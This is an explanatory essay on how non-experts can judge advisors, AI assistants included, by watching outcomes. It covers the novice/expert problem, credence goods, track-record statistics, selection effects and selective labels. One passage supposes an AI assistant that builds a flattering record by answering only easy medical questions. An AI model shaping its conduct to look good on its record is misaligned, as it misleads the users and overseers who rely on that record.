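# When non-experts can judge an unverifiable advisor by watching outcomes

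## The problem of judging an advisor whose advice you cannot check

People rely on doctors, lawyers, mechanics, financial advisors and now AI systems for advice in fields they do not know. They usually cannot tell from the advice alone whether it is good. They can see some of what happens after they follow it, and they tend to judge the advisor by that. Philosophers call the question of whether such judgments can be sound the "novice/expert problem". Economists have studied markets in which buyers cannot make such judgments, and they call what is sold there "credence goods".

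Suppose a driver finds coolant under her car. She describes the leak to an AI assistant and sends a photograph, and the assistant recommends a new radiator. A garage fits one, the leak stops, and the car runs well for a year. She knows that the car works, but not whether it needed a new radiator, because a new gasket might have stopped the leak for much less money. This invented case adapts an example that *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses to explain how a mechanic can cheat a customer.

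The AI assistant is the advisor here, meaning a person or AI system that recommends an action or states a claim in a field the listener does not know. The driver is a layperson (philosophers usually say "novice") because she does not know enough about cooling systems to assess advice about them. For her the recommendation is unverifiable advice, since she can neither follow the reasoning from the photograph to the radiator nor run a test that she trusts. Advice is unverifiable only relative to a particular listener; a driver who owned a pressure tester and knew how to use it could check the same recommendation directly. The outcome is whatever the layperson can observe after the advisor gives the advice or she follows it, in this case a dry garage floor and a working car. The assistant's track record is a list of its past recommendations with the outcome of each.

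### The novice/expert problem

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) traces the problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether one man can find out, by examining another, if he knows what he claims to know, and whether he could tell a real doctor from a pretender (170d-e). The speakers are considering a proposal that temperance is knowing what one knows and does not know. Socrates concludes that a person with only this kind of knowledge might recognise that the other man knows something, but not that what he knows is medicine, and so could not pick out the pretender.

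*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) gave the problem its starkest modern form, claiming that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. According to *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi 2007), Hardwig based this claim on the observation that he believes many things for which he has no evidence. He can imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, for him to do so in general. Hardwig held that people can still gain knowledge from experts, but as Goldman points out, calling the reliance blind seems to imply that the layperson has no rational justification for it.

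Goldman replies that a layperson lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion but may have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones. One of his examples shows how little knowledge of the field this judgment can require. Someone in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a bystander name the make and colour of each passing car, and it seems reasonable for her to believe him. Then she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. She no longer has grounds to believe him, even though she has learned nothing about the cars.

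Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a hearer has some reason to accept whatever a speaker asserts, even with no information about the speaker. Goldman leaves open whether they are right, but objects that the principle doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because the hearer cannot accept both claims. He therefore asks whether laypeople who lack the time, money or ability to become experts can have good reason to trust one rival expert over another.

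Grundmann, in the later book chapter *Experts*, distinguishes Goldman's question from the question whether a single advisor is an expert. The driver faces the single-advisor question if she consults only her AI assistant, and Goldman's if her mechanic disagrees with the assistant. Scientists can judge a colleague's claims by comparing them with their own opinions on the subject. The driver can't do this in either case, because she has no opinions about radiators that could serve as a standard. She also can't rely on which advice sounds more convincing, since, as Grundmann notes, laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive.

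Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that remain open to her:

- She can listen to the experts defend their views and attack each other's, and notice which of them has an answer to each objection.
- She can find out how many other experts agree with each side.
- She can look at how people who know the field have appraised each expert, including through degrees and licences.
- She can ask whether either expert has an interest or a bias that might distort the advice.
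- She can examine each expert's track record.

What follows considers only track records. Other kinds of evidence are useful, but they leave a gap that track records might fill. Grundmann thinks a quack can perform as well as a competent expert in debate, or better. An advisor can also be honest and impartial without being competent. Agreement among experts helps only if the layperson already knows whose agreement counts and those experts judge with some independence. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he would follow the first into an error as readily as into a truth. Asking the same AI model the same question twice probably comes close to this case. A track record, by contrast, can include outcomes that the layperson sees for herself.

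Philosophers disagree about how useful track records are to laypeople. Goldman thinks they may be the layperson's best source of evidence. Grundmann thinks they work only in certain disciplines and are often accessible only to other experts. He thinks laypeople should instead rely on the consensus of scientists, trusting the scientific community to select competent members. This suits a question about climate change better than one about a leaking car, because the scientific community has not selected the mechanic or the AI assistant and has no consensus about a particular car's radiator.

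### Search, experience and credence goods

To study the same difficulty, economists classify products and services by when, if ever, the buyer learns what she needs to know about them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, summarises the scheme, most of which goes back to Phillip Nelson in 1970. The buyer can learn the characteristics of a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before the purchase. She learns those of an experience good, such as wine, only after she has bought or consumed it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, for which the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the one she bought was the one she needed.

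Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples of this problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after a repair is done and paid for, because the service may have been unnecessary or never provided. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* explains why a good result does not show that the service was needed. Brake shoes replaced too early work just as well as those replaced in time, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix is as well afterwards as one who has lost a diseased one. A bad result does not prove neglect either. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition when the dentist last checked it.

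Some economists also use "credence good" for any good whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as organic food. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) distinguishes this meaning from the one above. A buyer of organic vegetables knows what she wants but cannot see whether she got it, whereas the driver does not even know what her car needs. The rest of this discussion uses "credence good" only for cases like the driver's.

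The same classification applies to advice. When an AI assistant recommends a coat, the user can look at the coat before she buys it, and when it recommends a wine, she can taste the wine. With the radiator, she cannot tell whether the recommendation was right even after using it. Goldman counts car repair among the cases in which laypeople can verify expertise, since they can watch the car return to working order, while economists use it as a standard case in which the buyer cannot tell whether the advice was right. The two positions are compatible because a working car is evidence that the advisor can name a repair that succeeds, but doesn't show whether a cheaper repair would also have succeeded.

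### Checking the advice itself

An outcome comes after the advice and other causes can affect it, whereas a check examines the advice directly. The clearest recent example of a check is in mathematics, where a computer can now confirm a proof that hardly anyone understands.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and came with no paper for human readers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

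*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice software does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this works in Lean, where every proof has to pass through a small trusted program called the kernel. Since the kernel might contain a bug, Lean's developers recommend that users also export the proof and run it through several checkers written by other people, in the hope that no two share the same flaw.

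The Lean community applied this procedure to Alpöge's files within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their certificate rests on four findings. Number theorists had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks in which a second kernel went through 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. He published his scripts so anyone can repeat the checks.

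A person who knows no number theory can therefore rely on the result without asking how often Claude has been right before or whether Alpöge is honest, and without waiting for anything to happen. A 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day, but it was written by hand in the ordinary way. Torres records that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. To judge whether the draft was sound, a layperson would have had to decide whom to believe.

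Even a machine-checked proof requires some trust in other people. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". One thing readers may take on trust is that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample to the two-line version. Lean would reject any proof of that version but accepts the statement as well formed, so a person has to notice that it is the wrong statement. OpenAI released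 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

Friedman's point is fair, but the layperson is no longer relying on the advisor's authority. She trusts the people who read the statement and a procedure that works the same way for every proof, which strangers with no stake in the result can rerun. The driver has no comparable check on the advice about her radiator. She can only observe the car, whose condition depends on the garage's workmanship, her driving and chance as well as on the advice.

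For an outcome to inform her about her advisor, four conditions must hold:

1. The outcome is visible to her.
2. It depends on the quality of the advice.
3. She can compare it with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the advice had been different or if she had not followed it.
4. The advisor has not shaped its conduct to the test, for example by choosing recommendations for how the result will look to her.

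## What a track record proves, and how long it has to be

When all four conditions hold, a layperson should be able to learn something about an advisor from outcomes alone. But Goldman raises an obstacle to his own proposal. To use a track record, the layperson has to know which of the advisor's past claims were true, and it seems that only another expert could tell.

### How a claim becomes checkable

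Goldman removes the obstacle by distinguishing esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can judge, from exoteric statements, which anyone can judge. Whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on a person's position, which can change with time. His example is the statement that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people could only guess whether this was true when he was writing, but anybody on the street in Santa Fe will know on that day.

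His argument has five steps:

1. An advisor makes a claim that is esoteric for the layperson at the time.
2. The claim later becomes exoteric, and the layperson sees that it was true.
3. The same advisor does this repeatedly.
4. Lucky guessing is a poor explanation for so many successes.
5. The advisor therefore probably has some way of knowing that the layperson lacks, which Goldman describes as a special fund of information and a method for using it.

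The layperson never learns what the method is, and she doesn't need to become an expert herself.

Car repairs and medical treatments fit the same pattern. An untrained person usually cannot name the right remedy beforehand, but she can see whether it works. Goldman adds that the car or patient should recover faster than untreated ones, since some problems clear up by themselves.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen accepts the general idea but finds Goldman's version too narrow. He thinks "It's going to rain tomorrow" was never esoteric, because the only difficulty is that nobody can verify it yet. Some good tests also involve no statement. To test a self-described expert axe-thrower, one can hand over an axe and point to a target. Similarly, a user can test a spreadsheet formula written by an AI assistant by entering it and looking at the total.

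Goldman admits that laypeople can rarely consult track records directly. A juror in a civil trial, for instance, cannot research the past claims of two expert witnesses. But he thinks trust can extend from a few proven experts to many others. If an expert with a good record trains other people, they probably have similar knowledge, and if she vouches for a colleague, that is evidence of the colleague's expertise too. This evidence is weaker than the person's own track record, because some experts teach better than others or certify students more strictly.

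Nguyen describes how trust can extend to whole fields in a similar way. He cannot assess what an aeronautical engineer tells him, but planes rarely crash, so he has reason to trust the profession and the licences it grants. Working nuclear reactors give him reason to trust nuclear engineers. Those engineers rely on particle physics, so he also has some reason to trust particle physicists, even though he could not judge any of their results.

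### How much one outcome counts

The argument depends most on the fourth step. Goldman defends it by pointing out how many possible answers a question can have. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from. A correct answer to such a question is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

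Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how unlikely. In its odds form it reads:

*odds after the outcome = odds before the outcome × likelihood ratio*

The odds are the probability that the advisor is skilled divided by the probability that she is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the outcome if she is skilled divided by its probability if she is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the outcome shifts them.

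Suppose only one medicine in 10,000 would cure a patient, and a competent doctor would find it half the time. A guesser would find it with probability 0.0001, so a cure is 5,000 times as likely from a competent doctor as from a guesser (0.5 / 0.0001). Someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against the doctor being competent should move to 50 to 1 in favour after a single cure.

The ratio is large only when few of the possible answers would have led to the same visible result. If 500 of the 10,000 medicines would have relieved the patient, a guesser succeeds 5% of the time and the ratio falls to 10. The driver's radiator is closer to this case. A garage can replace dozens of parts in a car, but a new gasket might have stopped the leak too, so the dry floor is weaker evidence for the AI assistant than the number of possible repairs would suggest. A correct prediction that there will be no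 eclipse today is almost no evidence of skill, because anyone could make it every morning and hardly ever be wrong.

### How many outcomes it takes

Many questions that people ask advisors have only two answers, such as whether to sell a house now or wait a year. A guess is then right half the time, so a single success proves little. Suppose an advisor is either right 60% of the time or just flipping a coin. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that she is the 60% advisor by 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Six right out of ten multiplies the odds by only 1.22. Short records are also often misleading, because in ten outcomes a 60% advisor gets five or fewer right about 37% of the time, and a coin-flipper gets six or more right about 38% of the time.

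To find out how long the record should be, the layperson has to decide how often she is willing to be wrong. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance that a coin-flipper passes the test and to want an 80% chance that a skilled advisor passes. If the skilled advisor is right with probability *p*, the number of outcomes needed is approximately:

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

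The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that cut off the top 5% and the top 20%. The table shows the results and how long each record would take if the layperson saw one clear outcome a week.

| Advisor's accuracy | Outcomes needed | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 2 months |
| 70% | 37 | 9 months |
| 60% | 153 | 3 years |
| 55% | 617 | 12 years |
| 51% | about 15,500 | about 300 years |

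Because of the formula's denominator, halving the advisor's advantage over a coin flip roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed. A layperson can therefore recognise an excellent advisor from her own experience, but probably not a slightly useful one. Choosing between rival advisors, Goldman's original problem, takes even longer. At the same error rates, she would need about 1,200 outcomes from each to tell an advisor who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time, if they answer separate sets of questions.

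Even a record of the recommended length does not prove skill by itself, because the conclusion also depends on how likely the advisor was to have skill before the record was seen. Suppose the 60% advisor gets 92 of 153 questions right, which gives a combined likelihood ratio of about 24. If only one advisor in ten has any skill, the probability that this one does is a little under three in four.

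All these figures assume that the outcomes are independent and that the layperson can tell right answers from wrong ones. If she misjudges some answers, or if several outcomes have the same cause, she needs a longer track record.

### Lucky advisors in a crowd

The calculation so far applies to an advisor the layperson picked before seeing the record. But people usually pick an advisor because the record is good. If 1,024 people each guess the answers to ten yes/no questions, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. That person's record looks like strong evidence of skill to anyone who doesn't know about the other 1,023.

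If ten advisors who are right 80% of the time join the group, each has about an 11% chance of a perfect ten, so about one of them should achieve it too. A layperson who looks only at perfect records therefore finds roughly as many guessers as skilled advisors. A skilled advisor is about 110 times as likely as a guesser to have a perfect record, but guessers outnumber skilled advisors by about 100 to 1, so the two ratios nearly cancel.

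A single advisor can produce the same effect by making many predictions and advertising only the correct ones. To establish Goldman's third step, that the advisor is repeatedly right, a layperson therefore needs a complete list of the advisor's claims, including the failures, and some idea of how many other advisors were trying. If she can't get this information, she can start a new count that leaves out the outcomes that brought the advisor to her attention. A guesser who got the first ten predictions right will get about five of the next ten right.

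### Harms too rare to show up

An advisor who is nearly always right can still be dangerous if the few errors are disastrous, and counting correct answers is a poor way to detect this. Drug safety researchers face the same problem when a trial shows no cases of a side effect they are worried about, and they use a simple method called the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of *n* patients suffers the harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, provided there are more than about 30 patients.

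If advice causes serious harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* cases without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a harm rate of 1%, the chance of 300 cases without harm is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Such a record is good evidence against rates above 1%, but it is compatible with any lower rate. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without harm. Someone who has followed an advisor ten times without harm can rule out only rates above about 26%.

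*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 30 of the 300 clean cases concern elderly people, the limit for that group is about 10%. The article also warns that the rule can make an unobserved harm look more frequent than it is. The limit is the highest rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

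A clean record is also only as reliable as the search for harm behind it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to advice. Someone who follows bad pension advice may think it harmless for twenty years because she has not yet retired.

Harms that also occur without the advice make the count even harder to interpret. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study with a planned sample of 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a population like this, so they added a comparison group of similar size. A layperson who watches only her own results has no comparison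 group.

### When one AI model advises millions of people

Going by the table, one person will rarely see enough outcomes to judge a moderately good advisor. An AI model that advises millions of people could pass the same test within days if somebody collected the outcomes. A million cases without a particular rare harm would put an upper bound of about 3 in a million on its rate, which no human doctor's record could do. But each user sees only her own few results, so the benefit depends on pooling outcomes and on whether the people who report them resemble those who don't.

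Pooled outcomes from one model also contain less information than the same number of independent outcomes, because the model's copies share its errors. The copies resemble Goldman's experts who follow a leader into errors as readily as into truths. Once the leader's opinion is known, each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. Copies given the same question may still answer somewhat differently, because the software usually chooses words partly at random.

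Outcomes on different questions are more useful than repeated outcomes on the same question. If the model correctly diagnoses a leaking radiator for one user and a worn clutch for another, both results are evidence about its knowledge of cars, as they would be for a mechanic. The number of distinct questions therefore matters more than the number of users. Statisticians adjust for repetition by dividing the number of outcomes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of outcomes per question and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes on the same question. Suppose a million users ask the same 50 questions, 20,000 users for each. With a correlation of only 0.1, the million outcomes provide as much evidence as about 500 independent ones, fewer than the 617 needed to recognise an advisor that is right 55% of the time.

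Shared errors matter most for rare harms. One doctor's false belief about a drug harms only that doctor's patients, while the same error in an AI model can reach everyone who asks it about the drug. Even a long track record won't reveal the error until someone asks.

The record also belongs to a particular version of the model, and a new version has no outcomes of its own. The old record is still relevant, roughly as a teacher's record is relevant to a student in Goldman's account. The same company probably used similar methods and data for both versions, so the old results can inform the layperson's starting odds. But the new version may have lost an ability, and combining the two records would hide this. If versions change every few months, a user who sees one outcome a week will never reach 153 outcomes with any version.

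### Whether reading a record already takes expertise

Some philosophers doubt that this kind of arithmetic can help laypeople, because laypeople may not be able to interpret the records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that track records and Goldman's other kinds of evidence are signs of reliability. But he denies that a layperson can use them to decide whom to trust, because applying them takes expertise in the cases where she most needs help.

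Levy grants that one mechanic may have a visibly better record of repairs than another. Maintenance is harder to judge, because new brakes that work well don't show that the old ones needed replacing. A customer could ask how often her friends' mechanics recommend new brake pads, but her friends may drive differently or on different roads. Levy says a fair comparison would require a wide sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

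In public disputes, experts may not agree on what the outcomes were. Levy's example is the effect of the 2008 recession on deaths, which matters for judging economists' warnings about the harms of COVID lockdowns. One study attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to the recession, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. Yet other evidence suggests that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists cannot settle how the recession affected deaths, a layperson can hardly use that outcome to score economists' predictions. In other disputes, such as the one over climate change, one side may try to obscure the record.

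Levy concludes that people use track records to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts the major scientific journals will trust the results they report, and one who trusts a sceptical news channel will trust its version of the same events. Checking more carefully will not help people whose starting points are bad. Levy argues that disputes tend not to last where records are plain enough for anyone to read: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".

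This account is convincing for long-running public controversies but less so for ordinary advice. A person in Santa Fe who sees the sky go dark is not extending trust from one institution to another. The claim that people have already used the obvious evidence also fits old disputes better than new advisors, because when a company releases a new AI model, nobody has had time to compare its advice with the outcomes.

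Levy's objection regains some force as the required record gets longer, because a layperson then relies less on what she has seen herself. She can count eight outcomes but probably not 617, so for the longer record she has to use somebody else's list. She must trust that the list is complete, with no failures removed, and that whoever compiled it scored the answers fairly. These matters are easier to judge than climate science, and several independent organisations can keep separate lists.

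Grundmann raises the related worry that inferring the truth of an expert's theories from correct predictions assumes scientific realism, the view that successful theories succeed because they describe the world correctly. Philosophers dispute this view. The worry matters much less to the driver than to someone who wants to know what the world is like, because the driver needs the advisor's next recommendation to work and doesn't need to know why it does.

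### Early luck among experts who watch each other

A layperson who cannot read the records might let experts judge one another, since they can see and understand each other's past claims, and then trust whichever expert the others respect most. In *Track Records*, Huang tested this idea with a computer simulation of a scientific community. The simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six values from 0 to 1. At each step, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises its beliefs, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. Each can see how accurately the others have predicted the tosses so far.

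Huang compared two versions of the model. In the baseline, the scientists rank each other but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, most of them also move their beliefs towards the average belief of the scientists with the best records. The group they consult ranges from the top 5% of the community to the top half, depending on the scientist.

Across 600 runs of 100 steps each, consulting the top performers made the community less accurate on average. Prestige also became a much worse guide to who had accurate beliefs. The early leaders owed their position partly to luck, and the others copied their mistakes. Longer records did little to correct the ranking, because the scientists had come to hold similar beliefs. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a series of tosses barely distinguishes a scientist who estimates 70% from one who estimates 72%.

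The community became much more accurate when the scientists waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone, and modestly more accurate when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Huang doubts that either change is easy to make in practice. Many fields produce too few outcomes for scientists to wait, and it makes little sense for any individual to seek out colleagues with poor records, even if the community would benefit.

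In the baseline version, where nobody copied anyone, good records soon became a reliable sign of accurate beliefs. A driver who compares mechanics' records is closer to this case, because she doesn't change what the mechanics believe. The result therefore doesn't show that laypeople who compare records directly will go wrong. Huang also discusses more favourable models. Gerhard Schurz recommends that complete novices imitate the best performers so far, although success in his model means only doing as well as the best available expert. Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman found that scientists who learn slowly whom to consult, and who see only the results of those they have consulted, can form networks in which the less reliable come to depend on the more reliable.

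Huang's warning applies instead to a layperson who judges experts by their reputation among other experts rather than by their records. It also applies when the experts have copied each other before she compares them. Their records will then look alike, so comparing them won't reveal an error they share.

### Fields where no claim becomes checkable

In some fields, waiting for outcomes does not help, because outsiders cannot recognise success even afterwards. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no test that a non-expert can interpret and no link to another field that has one. He considers morality and the arts the most likely examples. An AI assistant might advise a user to tell a dying relative an unwelcome truth. The user will see how the relative reacts, but the reaction does not show whether telling the truth was right. Someone with poor moral judgment could watch a hundred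 such outcomes and learn nothing about whether the advice was good.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi, whose argument Nguyen discusses, concludes that moral expertise is of no use to anybody, because only moral experts can identify a moral expert, and they don't need one. Nguyen replies that this overlooks most people, who have some moral judgment and know that it has gaps. One of his examples is a man who knows he is insensitive about race and asks a friend whose judgment he has found sound on other moral questions. Another is a student whose academic advisor keeps producing arguments that the student had missed but accepts on reflection. The student can reasonably conclude that the advisor is the better judge, although no outcome has proved it.

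Nguyen's reply allows moral advice to be useful, but the person choosing an advisor has to rely on the same judgment that she wants the advisor to improve. Someone with fairly good moral judgment will tend to choose well and get better, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an advisor who makes him worse. Nguyen calls the second case a runaway echo chamber and thinks it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. On a cognitive island, a person who chooses a bad advisor may find only agreement, without the noticeable failures that would eventually follow in a field with visible outcomes.

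People with different moral views also cannot use an expert to settle their disagreement, because they would choose different experts for the same reasons that they disagree. Nguyen takes this point from Sarah McGrath, who observes that morality has no equivalent of an eye test to show whose vision is faulty. The sample sizes in the table do not apply here, since nobody can mark an expert's answers right or wrong in a way that both sides accept.

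### From questions that resolve to questions that do not

An advisor may have a long record on questions with quick answers and still be untested on the question the layperson cares about. Forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level are an example. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that nobody can score forecasters on the arrival of such systems because it is a single event that has not happened.

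Forecasters do have records on shorter-term questions, such as whether an AI system would score above 90% on a certain exam by 2025. A forecaster can be well calibrated on these, meaning events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues warn that the same person may be poorly calibrated on vague questions about the distant future. They also find no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers or to people with proven skill at forecasting in general. An older analysis they cite, of 95 predictions about the timing of AI, could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had already failed.

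The review offers this as a caution and does not measure how well accuracy carries over from short-run to long-run questions. Suppose that 90% of advisors who are good at long-run questions are also good at short-run ones, and that 60% of those who are bad at long-run questions are good at short-run ones too. A perfect short-run record, however long, can at most prove that an advisor is good at short-run questions. The likelihood ratio for long-run skill is then 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so by Bayes' rule even odds rise only to a probability of 60%.

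The limit would be higher if fewer advisors who are bad at long-run questions did well on the short-run ones. It therefore helps to choose test questions that require the same knowledge as the question of interest. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and systematically comparing influential models with events as they occur. Similarly, someone who wants retirement advice from an AI assistant could check its explanation of this year's tax rules and its estimate of next year's pension statement. These checks would expose an assistant that misunderstands pensions, but would reveal much less about whether it has correctly judged the next thirty years of investment returns.

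## What would have happened without the advice

A long record of good outcomes can mislead if most of them would have happened anyway. Goldman touched on this when he said that treated patients should recover faster than untreated ones. Statisticians make the comparison precise by giving each case two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is the result if the person follows the advice, and *Y*(0) is the result if she does not. The effect of the advice is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Only one of the two results happens, so nobody can observe the effect in a single case.

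For the driver with the coolant leak, *Y*(0) depends on what she would have done instead of fitting a new radiator. The advice helped her if she would have ignored the leak, but perhaps not if she would have bought a gasket.

Suppose one medical advisor gives useless advice about a mild complaint from which 90% of people recover unaided. Another treats a serious illness and raises the recovery rate from 40% to 70%.

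| Per 100 patients | Useless advisor | Skilled advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover unaided | 90 | 40 |
| Recover with the advice | 90 | 70 |
| Recover because of the advice | 0 | 30 |

A layperson sees only the middle row, where the useless advisor has 90 recoveries and the skilled advisor has 70. A longer record makes her more confident in the wrong choice. At the same error rates as before, about 50 patients per advisor are enough to establish that the useless advisor's patients do better. A patient who recovers under the skilled advisor also cannot tell whether the advice was the reason. If the advice never harms anyone, it caused 30 of the 70 recoveries, or 43%.

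### Problems that were going to improve anyway

People tend to ask for help when a problem is at its worst. Bad luck is usually part of the reason it got that bad, and the luck is unlikely to be as bad next time, so later measurements tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can make useless advice look effective to anyone who compares their situation before and after the advice.

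*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey, for patients who are often in hospital. After these patients went home, nurses, social workers and health workers visited them, coached them in managing their illnesses and went with them to medical appointments. The researchers randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of programme patients had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of those who received usual care. Looking only at programme patients before and after enrolment would have wrongly suggested a large benefit, because their probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before.

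The entry rules explain almost all of the 38-point fall. Patients could enrol only if they had been in hospital in the preceding six months, so the earlier rate was 100% by definition and was almost certain to fall. When the researchers used the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the same patients appeared to get worse by 29 points. *Digital health tools and point solutions* warns that companies selling health programmes may overstate their savings in the same way, by enrolling people who have just had a heart attack and comparing their costs with the previous year's.

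### Advisors who choose easy cases

In December 1990 New York State began publishing the death rates of each hospital's heart bypass patients, and later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994.

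Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. The average severity of bypass patients' illness, measured by their hospital use in the previous year, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. It did not fall among heart attack patients as a whole, whom hospitals can't easily select because they arrive as emergencies. In a survey they cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

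Surgeons had reasons to prefer healthier patients even though their results were adjusted for patients' risk. A state's statisticians may know that a patient has diabetes, but the surgeon also knows how severe it is and can choose patients who are less risky than the adjustment assumes. Weak surgeons do almost as well as strong ones when their patients are fairly healthy, so they are harder to identify. A few unlucky deaths can also ruin a surgeon's reputation, even if the adjustment is correct on average.

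The report cards helped some of the sickest patients find teaching hospitals. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had the operation, so they would have missed any rise in deaths among patients whom surgeons turned away.

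An AI assistant that answers easy medical questions and sends people with harder ones to a doctor would build a good record in the same way, even if nobody designed it to.

### Decisions that hide their own results

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from seeing the result that would show whether it was right. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes a small-loans company that wanted to compare its loan officers with an AI system. When an officer approved a loan that the system would have refused, the company could see whether the borrower repaid. But when an officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

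*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrestee on a signature or demands cash bail. The judge may see a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores risk mainly from age and criminal history. In 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, and in 89 of these the judge demanded cash when the formula favored release on a signature. Nobody knows whether those 89 people would have reoffended if released that way. If all of them would have, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the formula was. These cases alone therefore leave the difference between the judge's and the formula's error rates uncertain over a range of about 19 percentage points.

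The problem favours cautious advisors, because the harm from unnecessary caution is hard to see. If an AI assistant tells the driver not to buy a certain used car, she will probably never find out how well it would have run.

### People who follow only some of the advice

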